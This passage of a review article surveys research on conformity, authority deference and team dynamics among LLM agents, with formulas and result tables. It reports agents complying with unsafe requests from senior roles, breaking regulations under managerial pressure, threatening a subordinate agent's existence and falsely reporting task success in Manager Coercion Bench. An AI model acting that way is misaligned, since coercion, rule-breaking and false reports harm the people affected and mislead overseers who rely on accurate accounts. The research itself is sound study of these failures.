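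Finally, it matters who can read whom. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had groups of seven agents judge 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had examined in the first half of 2025. In some groups the agents sat in a ring and read two neighbours each. In others everyone read everyone, or a central agent collected the others' verdicts and decided alone. In most conditions a formula, not the model, settled each agent's new position:

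score = [α × own confidence × own verdict + (1 − α) × sum of (neighbour's confidence × neighbour's verdict)] / [α × own confidence + (1 − α) × sum of neighbours' confidence]

A verdict is coded as 0 for true and 1 for false, a score of at least 0.5 becomes "false", and α sets how much weight agents give to their own view. Some of the conformity therefore comes from the arithmetic of this rule. Suppose that all agents are equally confident and α is 0.75, so each neighbour's view has a weight of 0.25. An agent with two neighbours never changes its verdict, because its own weight of 0.75 exceeds their combined 0.5. An agent with six neighbours changes its verdict when five of them disagree, because their combined weight is 1.25, while the agent and its one supporter have a combined weight of 1.

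The researchers also ran the groups without the formula, which is a better test of the models themselves because they respond to the text of their neighbours' messages. GPT-4o groups took an average of 6.9 rounds to agree when each agent read two neighbours and 5.0 when it read all six. Accuracy rose from 71% to 76%, but Han and colleagues say only that the standard errors were below nine points, so the gain could be noise. In the runs with the formula, denser networks and a lower α made groups confidently wrong more often.

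When a group had a central agent, the result depended mainly on that agent's ability. A GPT-4o centre with GPT-3.5 on half of its branches reached 82% accuracy, while a GPT-3.5 centre with GPT-4o on half of its branches reached 77%. The centre also agreed more often with agents running on its own model, a pattern similar to Soffer and colleagues' family effect. However, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they would often agree even without favouritism.

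### Consensus that nobody asked for

The experiments so far put one agent under pressure from others whose answers the researchers largely controlled. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; revised version in *Science Advances*, 2026), every agent could change its opinion. The basic experiment had 50 agents, each starting with one of two arbitrary opinions. At each step the program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the others' current opinions and asked it to choose again. The prompt contained no instruction to agree with anyone.

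Groups running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs, with each agent choosing about ten times on average. Groups running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. The researchers described nearly all the models they tested with one curve:

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the lead of the first opinion, calculated as its supporters minus its opponents, divided by the size of the group. P(m) is the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion. The "majority force" β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and when β = 0 the agent chooses at random. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Physicists use the same equation to describe atoms in a magnet, which tend to line up with one another.

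Suppose 30 of 50 agents hold the first opinion, so that m = 0.2. At β = 1, an agent chooses that opinion about 60% of the time, which matches its current share, so the lead does not grow. At β = 3.75, a value that fits GPT-4 Turbo, the agent chooses it 82% of the time and the lead grows quickly.

Unanimity needs a β well above 1 because agents occasionally go against the majority even when nearly everyone agrees. At β = 2 they do so about 1.8% of the time, or roughly one agent in a group of 50. A larger group is more likely to contain such an agent, so the β it needs rises with size, approximately as half the natural logarithm of the number of agents. For most models, the actual β fell as the group grew. The largest group that can reliably agree is therefore about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

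De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with "Dunbar's number", an estimate that people can maintain about 200 relationships. The comparison is loose, because no people performed the task, and maintaining relationships is very different from choosing between two arbitrary labels. The prompt also gave the agents nothing but the list to base a choice on. Following the majority was therefore the obvious choice, although an agent could have chosen at random or gone against the majority, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did to some extent when the lead was small.

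A follow-up by the same group used opinions on which the models did lean towards one side. According to Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, it covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions on subjects such as environmental policy. Groups of 50 often settled on a position that their members would not have chosen alone, because early exchanges had by chance created a majority for it. A few agents programmed never to change their position could also switch a group to the other opinion, and the group kept that opinion after the researchers removed them.

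Agents can reach a consensus without seeing a majority. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) uses a naming game in which two agents at a time each choose one of two words, gaining 100 points if they match and losing 50 if they do not. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups far too large to run directly.

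Most groups ended up with a single word, and group size affected which one. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" had no preference at the start, yet groups of three settled on "African" 59.9% of the time, groups of ten 72.0%, groups of 100 98.1%, and groups of 1,000 practically always. A few chance matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but they average out in a large one, where a slight bias in how the model responds to its history decides the result. The outcome can even reverse the model's initial preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

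The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a test at one size may be a poor guide to another. Larger groups became more predictable in Flint and colleagues' study, whereas De Marzo and colleagues' larger groups stopped agreeing. One likely reason is that Flint and colleagues' agents saw only their own recent encounters, so a bigger population did not give them more to read. They also earned points for matching, so adapting to their partners was a good strategy.

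### When following the majority is reasonable

Agents can also have good reason to follow a majority when there is a right answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and an agent is right about such questions 70% of the time. Seven peers, each independently right 60% of the time, all choose the other answer. Based on the agent's own record, the odds for its answer are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. Based on the peers' records, the odds for the other answer are (0.6/0.4)⁷, or about 17 to 1. The agent should switch, because the majority has about an 88% chance of being right. If the agent were right 99% of the time, it should keep its answer.

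Much of the evidence is consistent with agents weighing their peers' answers sensibly. Such an agent would conform more on hard questions and when facing larger majorities, and it would pay more attention to well-argued replies. Experiments in which the majority is always wrong measure only the errors that conforming causes. Among the agents that Hao and colleagues classed as strictly conforming, slightly more moved from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Soffer and colleagues cite research in which step-by-step reasoning made models less willing to accept a consensus, whether it was correct or wrong.

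The calculation depends heavily on the peers being independent. If the seven are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, their agreement counts as only one opinion, and the agent should keep its answer. Hao and colleagues found that copies of one model often agree before any contact, so a majority of copies is much weaker evidence than it appears. Conformity makes this worse because an agent that adopts the majority's answer enlarges the majority without adding evidence. Soffer and colleagues therefore recommend that each agent commit to an answer before seeing the others'.

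Other results are much harder to defend as a response to evidence. Putting names on a ballot adds no information about which fruit suits the room. The labels "Blue" and "Green" are no guide to who is good at logic, yet models followed a wrong majority four times as often when it shared their colour. The effect of the outside ally is stranger still. Replacing one of seven wrong peers with a correct outsider moves a vote from the wrong answer to the right one, so it should never make the wrong answer more attractive. It could do so only if the model treated an outsider's support for an answer as a reason to reject it.

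## Deference to rank and authority

An agent can also sway another without a majority behind it, if the prompt gives it a higher rank. Most of the evidence fits one measure:

status effect = rate of yielding to a high-status partner − rate of yielding to a low-status partner

The status effect is how much more often an agent gives way to a senior partner than to a junior one. If an agent gives way to a manager in 30% of disagreements and to a trainee in 20%, the effect is 10 percentage points. An effect of zero does not show that an agent is independent, because it may give way to everyone equally often. A positive effect counts as deference only if the senior partner's evidence is no better than the junior's, because senior people often know more and giving way to them is not always a mistake.

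### Conversations between unequal roles

For each of 14 pairs of roles, Vijjini and colleagues drew about ten pairs of personas from a public collection of character descriptions. Human judges saw a difference in power in 96.5% of the persona pairs. Six models then played both sides of conversations lasting up to 15 turns.

In the persuasion test, one agent tried to change the other's mind about a subject that suited their roles, starting from the first two turns of an existing dialogue. In the compliance test, one agent asked the other for something a model should refuse, using requests from a standard set of unsafe prompts. Some were fairly mild, such as a request for a dirty joke. Sometimes the senior agent made the attempt and sometimes the junior one. GPT-5 judged the outcomes, and human annotators agreed with it about 80% of the time.

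| Model | Persuaded by junior | Persuaded by senior | Complied with junior | Complied with senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

All twelve status effects are positive but small, between 1.6 and 6.4 points. None is close to the 65% of Milgram's subjects who obeyed to the end. For GPT-5, the effect is 2.5 points on persuasion and 2.2 on unsafe requests, although the latter means that a senior agent succeeds about 40% more often than a junior one. Larger models showed smaller effects on persuasion. In a separate comparison of Qwen2.5 models, for example, the effect was 4.7 points for the model with 7 billion parameters and 1.8 for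 the one with 72 billion.

This design can't show what causes the gap, because the agents wrote their own arguments after the opening, and an agent playing a principal may have argued more forcefully than one playing a teacher. *Belief in Authority* (2026) controlled what the agents said in a second experiment and found the same pattern, which suggests that role labels are enough to produce it. Roles whose influence comes from expertise or admiration had more effect than those whose influence comes from holding an office.

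Vijjini and colleagues also measured pronoun use. In studies of small human groups, leaders say "we" more and "I" less than other members. Four of the six models reproduced this pattern when their agents worked together on a task. With GPT-4.1, singular pronouns such as "I" made up 1.66% of the senior agents' words and 2.32% of the juniors', while plural pronouns such as "we" made up 3.66% and 2.94%. The Qwen and Phi models showed no difference.

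The other habit is language coordination, which means adopting a partner's style. Among people, the person with less power tends to do it more. The researchers counted eight kinds of common words, including articles, conjunctions and pronouns. Suppose pronouns make up 1% of the words when two principals talk and 4% when two teachers talk. A principal who uses 3% with a teacher is coordinating on pronouns, because 3% is closer to the teachers' rate. A speaker's score is the number of kinds of words, from 0 to 8, on which they coordinate.

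The four open-weight models scored between 6.0 and 7.1 in both roles, so seniors and juniors each moved towards the other's style. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored about 4, roughly the score expected by chance if a speaker's rate were equally likely to fall nearer either norm. The differences between ranks were not statistically significant, although Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* lists stronger coordination by juniors among the findings. In the same article, the computational linguist Mario Giulianelli suggests studying whether mirroring helps one agent persuade another, as it can help lower-status people.

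Vijjini and colleagues conclude that rank matters most early in a conversation, but their figures mostly show a general decline in persuasion rather than a weaker effect of status. Between turns 5 and 15, the seniors' success rate with Llama-3.1-8B fell from 26.6% to 24.6% and the juniors' from 20.5% to 18.9%, so the gap narrowed from 6.1 points to 5.7. On unsafe requests, the gap stayed at 2.0 points. GPT-5's gap in singular pronouns shrank from 0.52 points to 0.40, while its gap in plural pronouns grew from 0.46 to 0.55.

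Prompts can reduce the effect, but they may do so by making an agent almost impossible to persuade, whatever the speaker's rank. When GPT-5 was given a definition of authority bias and asked to show none, seniors persuaded it 1.8% of the time and juniors 1.6%. Llama-3.1-8B, given the same request, kept a gap of 4.9 percentage points.

### Titles, ability and credentials

Barkett isolates the effect of rank better by giving different titles to two copies of the same model, GPT-4.1-nano. Each agent rates how positive a film review is on a scale from 0 to 1, learns its partner's background, sees both ratings and rates the review again. An agent counts as deferring if its rating moves by more than 0.01 towards its partner's first rating. In other conditions, Barkett paired GPT-4.1-nano with the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each row of the table covers about 500 reviews.

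| Agents | Ranks | First agent defers | Second agent defers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | First is senior | 24.1% | 59.2% | 35.1 |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, then GPT-3.5 Turbo | First is senior | 37.1% | 77.6% | 40.5 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, then GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, then GPT-3.5 Turbo | None given | 75.8% | 75.4% | −0.4 |
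| GPT-4.1-nano, then GPT-3.5 Turbo | Second is senior | 77.1% | 74.1% | −3.0 |

Between identical models, the status effect was 35.1 points. Compared with agents of equal status, the junior deferred about 15 points more often and the senior about 18 points less often. Telling an agent it was senior therefore affected deference at least as much as telling it it was junior. *Belief in Authority* describes a similar mechanism, in which agents with authority hold their positions while ordinary agents remain open to changing theirs.

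Making GPT-3.5 Turbo the senior partner did not reverse the hierarchy, but the figures do not fully support Barkett's conclusion that differences in ability override rank. Neither agent was told which model its partner was, and one number for one film review reveals very little about ability. At equal rank, GPT-4.1-nano deferred to the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo almost as often as GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred to it.

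A simpler reading is that titles did not affect how often GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred, since it did so on 74% to 78% of reviews whatever its rank. Both agents may also have deferred more in mixed pairs because an agent can defer only when its partner disagrees, and different models disagree more often than copies of the same model.

The wording of the titles made a large difference. In a pilot, Barkett described the partners' credentials, such as degrees and years of experience, and found a nonsignificant gap of 6 points. The 35-point gap appeared when the prompts named a team leader and a trainee and stated whose judgment took precedence. That is close to an instruction to defer, so part of the result is simply the models following the prompt.

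A source's credentials can strongly influence a model's answers. Kumar (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a note in which a verified source endorsed a wrong answer. Seven of eight models then abandoned 45% to 88% of the answers they had got right without the note. Notes that sounded more authoritative had more effect.

Kumar also altered the internal activations of models from three open-weight families. Removing the pattern associated with sources lowered compliance with sources by 65 to 80 points, while removing the pattern associated with the user changed it far less. The reverse held for agreement with users. Training a model to defer less to its user may therefore leave it just as willing to accept claims in search results.

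In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether emphasising one agent's experience would change the treatment plan produced by a chain of five agents. The second agent recommended Plan A, following clinical guidelines. The third played a senior clinician with built-in biases and recommended Plan B, which was wrong. The fourth checked for procedural errors, and the fifth wrote the final plan. When the prompts did not mention the clinician's standing, the final plan was A in all ten runs. When the prompts for the last two agents emphasised the clinician's experience, it was B in all ten, even though those prompts also warned that authorities may be wrong.

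Ten runs of one pipeline are not enough evidence for Huang and colleagues to call this a deterministic failure. The fourth agent could check only for allergies, contraindications and dosing errors, so it could not reject Plan B for ignoring the guidelines. The experiment shows that adding one remark about a colleague can disable a safeguard that worked in every run without the remark.

### Auditors under pressure

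The agents in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) behaved quite differently. Wang gave nine current models a task for which professional standards specify when to change one's mind. Each agent assists Jordan Lee, a senior associate on the audit of a fictional manufacturer, by estimating what an account balance should be. In one case, the client has set aside $850,000 for customers who may not pay, but the audit team expected $1.95 million. The client attributes the difference to payment plans with two customers, worth $550,000 each, but documents only one, so the evidence supports $1.4 million.

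Someone then disputes the estimate without new evidence, calls it too high or too low, and asks the agent to reconsider. This person may be the partner in charge of the audit, a fellow associate or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). An agent counts as yielding if it moves its estimate by more than $110,000 in the requested direction. Wang followed each of the 432 first estimates with 15 different messages, each in a separate continuation of the conversation, which gave 6,480 replies. One of the messages was a neutral request to confirm or revise the estimate. The analysis uses the 5,565 replies that followed a correct first estimate.

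The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the models yielded than they made the same change after the neutral request. The first row combines three GPT-6 models and three Claude models.

| Models | Lower, partner | Lower, peer | Lower, CFO | Higher, partner | Higher, peer | Higher, CFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 and Claude | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 15.2 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 10.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.1 |
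| Qwen3.8 27B | 89.6 | 35.4 | 2.1 | 91.7 | 50.0 | 4.2 |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 18.8 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The client wants a lower estimate because it raises reported profit. Across all nine models, the CFO persuaded a model to lower its estimate in 2 of 371 trials. The partner had no more success with the GPT-6 and Claude models, but Gemma lowered its estimate for the partner every time and Qwen did so in 43 of 48 trials. Granite's results are too uncertain to interpret because only 16 of its first estimates were correct.

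The status effect is the partner's column minus the peer's. For the GPT-6 and Claude models, it is under 1 point for lower estimates and about 6 points for higher ones. For Qwen, it is 54 and 42 points. For Gemma, it is about 90 points for lower estimates and zero for higher ones, because Gemma followed higher estimates no matter who gave them.

Some of this deference is defensible. The partner supervises the work, so auditing standards treat their comments as legitimate input, and a larger reserve is the cautious choice. But the documents supported the original figure, and the more reliable models kept to it. When the partner asked for a higher estimate, Claude Opus 5.5 complied in 2% of trials and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 in 50%.

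Wang also tested whether hinting at a reward would make agents more likely to yield. In some messages, the partner mentioned that Jordan Lee might be promoted, or the CFO mentioned a coming vacancy at the client. Agents yielded in 52 of 1,484 trials with such a hint, compared with 194 of 1,484 with a neutral sentence about a meeting or an office move. They often referred the matter to someone more senior instead, doing so in 611 of 742 trials with the CFO's hint, compared with 40 with the neutral sentence.

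Responses to the partner's hint differed by developer. The GPT-6 models escalated in 72% of trials, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. The models had to choose one of four categories in every reply, and escalation was one of them, so these rates may be lower in a workplace where an agent has to think of that option itself.

Wang contrasts these results with studies of human auditors, who defer to superiors and, to some extent, to clients, but not to the advice of peers. The models differed mainly in resisting the client. The comparison is indirect because Wang tested no human participants, and a partner's request to reconsider is milder than the explicit instructions used in the human studies.

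### Managers, boards and rules

A manager's instruction can also conflict with a rule. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models acting as a company's purchasing chatbot and choosing a supplier of printer toner. Suppliers with an environmental certificate charged at least $5,200, while the cheapest one without it charged $2,800. A note from the legal department described a state regulation on such purchases. Before any manager intervened, the models' overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%.

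When the researchers added a manager's permission to choose any vendor, compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine. A board policy that put cost first lowered compliance more consistently, with five models complying in at most 4% of runs whatever the fine.

These tests used a mild version of the legal note, which said that a regulation covered the purchase but not that the company must use certified suppliers. An agent could reasonably have thought that the manager or the board was settling an open question. When the note stated a requirement and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time without pressure. Adding a small, unlikely fine reduced Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%, apparently because the model compared the expected fine with the saving.

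Employees who claimed the right to decide had mixed success. With the mild note and a small fine, one employee acknowledged the regulation but said the decision was theirs. GPT-OSS-120B still followed the regulation in 67% of runs, but Qwen 3.5 Flash did so in only 12%. An urgent deadline worked better than any claim of authority, and no model then followed the regulation in more than 9% of runs. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that models treat blunt assertions of power as a challenge and urgency as a legitimate fact about the situation. This seems to be true of only some models, since Qwen usually gave way to the employee's claim.

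Adding an instruction to follow the law regardless of what a user asks improved Grok 4.1 Fast's results by an average of 76 points across the pressure tactics, but GLM 4.7 Flash's by only 7. In 96% of the violations, the agent mentioned the regulation in its reply, so a person who read the reply could have seen that a rule applied.

Models may serve a superior's interests without being ordered to. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports 5,757 trials with eight models that advised a company and reported to its chief executive. When the executive's bonus depended on short-term earnings, the models recommended cutting long-term investment to raise those earnings. They did not do this when the bonus was tied to an irrelevant measure, so they were responding to what would benefit their superior. Telling the models to disregard the bonus countered this better than reminding them of other stakeholders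 or disclosing the conflict of interest in general terms.

### Agents in charge of others

Manager Coercion Bench (2026) tests how agents treat a subordinate. The model under test works at a data-analytics company and needs a small piece of work, such as a set of meeting notes, from an agent called Atlas. Atlas always declines politely. The model can write to Atlas again, report that the work is finished or report failure. It labels each message with a level on a nine-step scale of pressure, from a plain request to threats against Atlas's existence. Six models each did ten tasks, three times per task.

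In the basic version, the model is a coordinator with no formal authority over Atlas. Even so, the four models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations. Two Claude models did no more than rephrase the request, except for one threat in 60 conversations when the test was later repeated. The researchers also ran a version in which they hid the ladder and had another model rate the messages. There, changing only the title from coordinator to manager raised the four models' rate of such threats from 45% (109 of 240 conversations) to 69% (166 of 240).

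The scenario encourages threats to some extent. Atlas will be decommissioned if it does not perform, so a model that mentions this may be passing on a fact as well as applying pressure. An instruction not to coerce eliminated these threats in every model.

When the researchers removed the option to report failure, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely reported success in at least 20 of 30 conversations each. With the option restored, Grok never did and Gemini did once. The other four models never lied about the result, although DeepSeek V4 Pro threatened Atlas in nearly every conversation. Developers can therefore prevent most of the lying by giving agents an easy way to report failure, but they need a separate rule against threats.

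An agent in charge can also fail by passing on whatever its subordinates wrote. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2026) gave eight models senior roles modelled on real institutions. In one role, the model decided whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. Three vague reviews recommended the opposite of the real conference's decision, and one detailed review supported it. The models sided with the vague majority on 20% to 71% of papers. They would have made some of those decisions after reading the paper alone. The reviews raised the rate by 17 percentage points on average, with no increase for Claude Opus 5 and a 47-point increase for GLM-5.3.

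A second, higher-ranking chair reviewed the first chair's recommendation and agreed with it in 933 of 944 cases. Both chairs had the same paper and reviews, so this agreement may not be deference, but a second stage that changes about 1% of decisions offers little protection. By contrast, when the models acted as judges in court cases, they repeated a false statement from one side's lawyers in only 2.9% of rulings. The statement was about the procedural history, which the judges could check against the court record.

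### Why the results conflict

Newer models may be less easily swayed, though age cannot be the whole explanation. Wang cites a benchmark of 22 models in which advanced models accepted an authoritative false claim on at most 11% of questions, while an older model accepted it on 80%. Barkett's models were both relatively weak, and one dated from 2023. But Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B were current when Wang tested them, and both followed the partner almost every time. They are also fairly small, and in the conversations between unequal roles, smaller models deferred more to rank.

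Wang's explanation emphasises professional norms. Auditing standards state plainly that a client's opinion is not evidence, and the profession's ethics code treats a job offer from a client as a threat to independence. Nearly all the models acted accordingly. They varied more in their responses to the partner's requests and hints of promotion, where the rules leave more to judgment. Wang proposed this explanation after the results and did not test it by varying the norms, but other experiments support it. With no fine, Gemini 3 Flash complied 100% of the time when the note to the purchasing chatbot stated a requirement, and 40% of the time when the note only mentioned a regulation. Xie and colleagues found that listing the chair's duties in the prompt reduced agreement with the vague majority from 48% to 28%.

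The evidence available to the agent probably matters as much. A film review has no documented correct score, so Barkett's agents had little basis for disputing a partner's rating. Wang's agents had a file that supported one figure, and the judges had a court record. The clinical pipeline is the main counterexample, because its last two agents followed the senior clinician even though the record already contained a plan based on the guidelines. One of those agents had a narrow checklist and the other had to write a summary. Neither had to decide which plan the evidence supported, whereas Wang's agents had to produce and defend their own estimate.

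## Disagreement in teams: compromise, hedging and unreported problems

Deferring to a teammate makes sense when the teammate knows more. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams of agents do this. They cite research in which human teams matched their best member once the teams knew who that was, but they did not test human teams themselves.

Each team had four agents and no assigned roles. The agents answered alone, discussed the problem for four rounds and then answered again. A majority vote decided the team's answer. In two tasks, teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon or a fire at sea. A ranking's error was the total distance between each item's position and its position in an official expert ranking. In a third task, teams ranked four candidates for student president. The researchers either created an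 expert by giving one agent the relevant knowledge or split the knowledge among all four. They also gave teams of different models five sets of hard questions, on which the best-informed member varied by question.

### Finding the expert and using the expert

Pappu and colleagues measure a team's shortfall as

relative synergy gap = (best member's score − team's score) / best member's score

If the expert scores 80% and the team 68%, the gap is 12/80, or 15%. The subtraction is reversed for the ranking tasks, where a lower error is better.

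A team can fall short because it doesn't know who its expert is, or because it knows but doesn't make use of the expert. To separate these causes, the researchers told only some teams who the expert was. Any improvement from naming the expert is what teams had lost by not identifying the expert, and the remaining shortfall is what they lost by not using the expert's knowledge. The table gives the gaps for the ranking tasks.

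| Task | One expert, not named | One expert, named | Split knowledge, not named | Split knowledge, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 78.7% | 81.8% | 113.4% | 110.1% |
| Lost at sea | 55.6% | 58.6% | 50.1% | 42.1% |
| Student president | 98.7% | 73.5% | 66.0% | 17.3% |

In the survival tasks, naming the expert made almost no difference. Teams on the moon task had an average error of about 25 whether or not the expert was named, while the expert alone had an error of about 15. Naming the experts did help in the student election, where the remaining gap when knowledge was split was 17.3%, no larger than its standard error.

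Discussion alone did not cause the shortfall. When all four agents had the expert knowledge, moon teams had an error of 16.2, close to the lone expert's. The instructions don't explain it either, since they told the agents to adopt the expert's whole ranking and avoid averaging. An automated search for a better prompt produced one that recommended copying the expert exactly. This reduced the error from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert, but left the team very little to discuss. The ranking tasks used only Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small models from 2024, so newer models might do better.

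The results on the hard questions are less damning than the paper's summary of them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Question set | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
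| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

Teams that were told who the expert was fell short by 3.7% to 24.2%, and they beat the best single model on four of the five sets. Pappu and colleagues conclude that the shortfall for these teams was 6.3% to 41.1%, but those figures come from teams that were not told. Both ranges compare the team with the last column, not with its best member.

Neither comparison is quite fair. Naming the best-informed agent for each question gives away information about the answer that no single model had. The last column partly reflects luck, because if four agents guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one would be right 68% of the time. The evidence that teams waste expertise is therefore much stronger for the ranking tasks than for the hard questions.

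### Averaging the expert with everyone else

Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label turns from the teams that knew which member was the expert, to find out what went wrong in their conversations. The labels recorded whether non-experts deferred to the expert or proposed a middle position, which Pappu and colleagues call integrative compromise, and whether the expert held its position or adjusted it to suit the group. Two people checked 50 conversations and agreed with 94% of the labels.

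In one moon transcript, the expert explained that a portable heater was little use because the crew would be on the sunlit side in heated spacesuits. Another agent praised these "valid points" but proposed a compromise that would still move the heater up.

Teams that compromised more had larger gaps, with correlations of 0.55 on the moon task and 0.69 on the student election. Teams whose non-experts deferred more had smaller gaps. The sea task showed the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant. These correlations don't prove that compromise caused the errors, because a team that starts further from the expert's ranking has more to compromise about and is also likely to finish further away.

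The arithmetic makes the explanation plausible and also shows why compromise can protect a team. If an item belongs in 12th place, and the expert puts it there but three colleagues put it 4th, the average is 6th. That is six places off, while copying the expert would have given no error. If the item belongs in 4th place, and three agents put it there but a saboteur puts it 12th, the average is again 6th. The team is then two places off, while copying the saboteur would have put it eight places off.

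Pappu and colleagues tested this by giving one agent the worst possible ranking and telling it to harm the team. Performance barely fell, although they ran each condition only three times. The voting rule probably helped limit the damage, because the saboteur had only one vote. Nobody introduced the saboteur as an expert, so the test does not show what would happen if a team trusted the wrong agent.

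Teams did worse relative to their expert as team size rose from two to four to eight agents. This held in all three ranking tasks, whether or not the team knew who the expert was.

### Softened words

An agent can also keep its answer but state it more softly, for example by qualifying a claim or leaving out an objection. Measuring this requires a scale for hedging and something to compare the scores with. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) has a scale from 0 to 4 for hedging phrases such as "it seems" and "in some cases". The scale doesn't count complete capitulation as hedging, which is useful because the two are easy to confuse.

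*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that humans advising someone taking a quiz used hedging terms roughly 40% more often than models did. Models are evidently not always more tentative than people. But the models were trying to persuade a person, which is quite different from disagreeing with another agent.

The closest measurement among agents comes from *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), in which committees of two or three current models discussed 50 opinion questions from international surveys. With each reply, an agent reported whether it strongly agreed, leaned towards agreeing, leaned towards disagreeing or strongly disagreed with the message it was answering. Agents reported strong disagreement in only 9 of 7,797 replies.

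Without any instruction about tone, agents strongly agreed with 65% to 92% of messages, depending on the committee. When prompted to stress-test each position and not to agree without a good reason, they strongly agreed with 10% to 19%. Pairs of the same model mostly switched to qualified agreement (71% of replies) and leaned towards disagreement in 12% of replies, compared with 44% for pairs of models from different developers.

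Much of this agreement may be sincere, since the agents often gave the same answer before they had spoken. The milder labels were also imprecise. A separate model that read the replies without seeing the labels judged that 7% to 21% of those marked as leaning towards disagreement disagreed strongly, and that 19% to 28% of those marked as leaning towards agreement agreed strongly.

Whatever the agents wrote, their last answer matched their first in 92% to 97% of comparisons. Qian did find that an objection could weaken an agent's agreement with its own earlier statement. Before a turn, Qwen3.8-27B rated its earlier statement after reading either a peer's objection or neutral filler of similar length. In 46 of 55 cases, the objection lowered its most likely rating from "completely agree" to "mostly agree". The ratings of Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, rarely changed. The other agent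 never saw these ratings, so they show weaker endorsement but not hedging in conversation.

There is little direct evidence about hedging between agents. None of these studies compares how often agents soften their claims during a disagreement with how often the same agents do so when nobody disagrees.

### Agreement that comes too early

Researchers have more often measured whether a group agrees before it has good reason to. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with reflection, in which each agent reconsiders its answer alone. Debate was slightly more accurate than a majority vote on the initial answers, but it produced unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than reflection did. This matters because users are likely to find a unanimous answer reassuring.

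Batra and colleagues also made agents choose an answer before they wrote any reasoning. Among Qwen3.5-9B agents that changed their answer, this early choice already matched the new answer 65.4% of the time in debate, compared with 22.3% in reflection. In debate, the written reasons often seem to have come after the change of answer rather than causing it.

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) describes early agreement as sycophancy, or excessive agreeableness, between agents. It reports that this sycophancy ends disagreements before the group reaches a correct answer and makes debates less accurate than a single agent. *Silence is Not Consensus* (2025) examines medical teams and counts cases of "silent agreement", in which agents settle on a diagnosis without meaningful discussion or checking. One of its measures is the share of wrong diagnoses that followed silent agreement. That measure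 alone cannot show how often silent agreement led to a correct diagnosis.

Debate can also break up a consensus. In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), groups had no majority answer on 0.4% of questions before a standard debate and on 15.2% after one round. Among the agents that did agree, 5.0% gave replies that no longer contained any reasoning in one test, compared with 0.3% when every agent had to give a named ground for its claim. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) likewise treats conformity as only one of three ways in which reading peers' messages can worsen reasoning, along with sensitivity to the added text and failures in how the group reaches its consensus.

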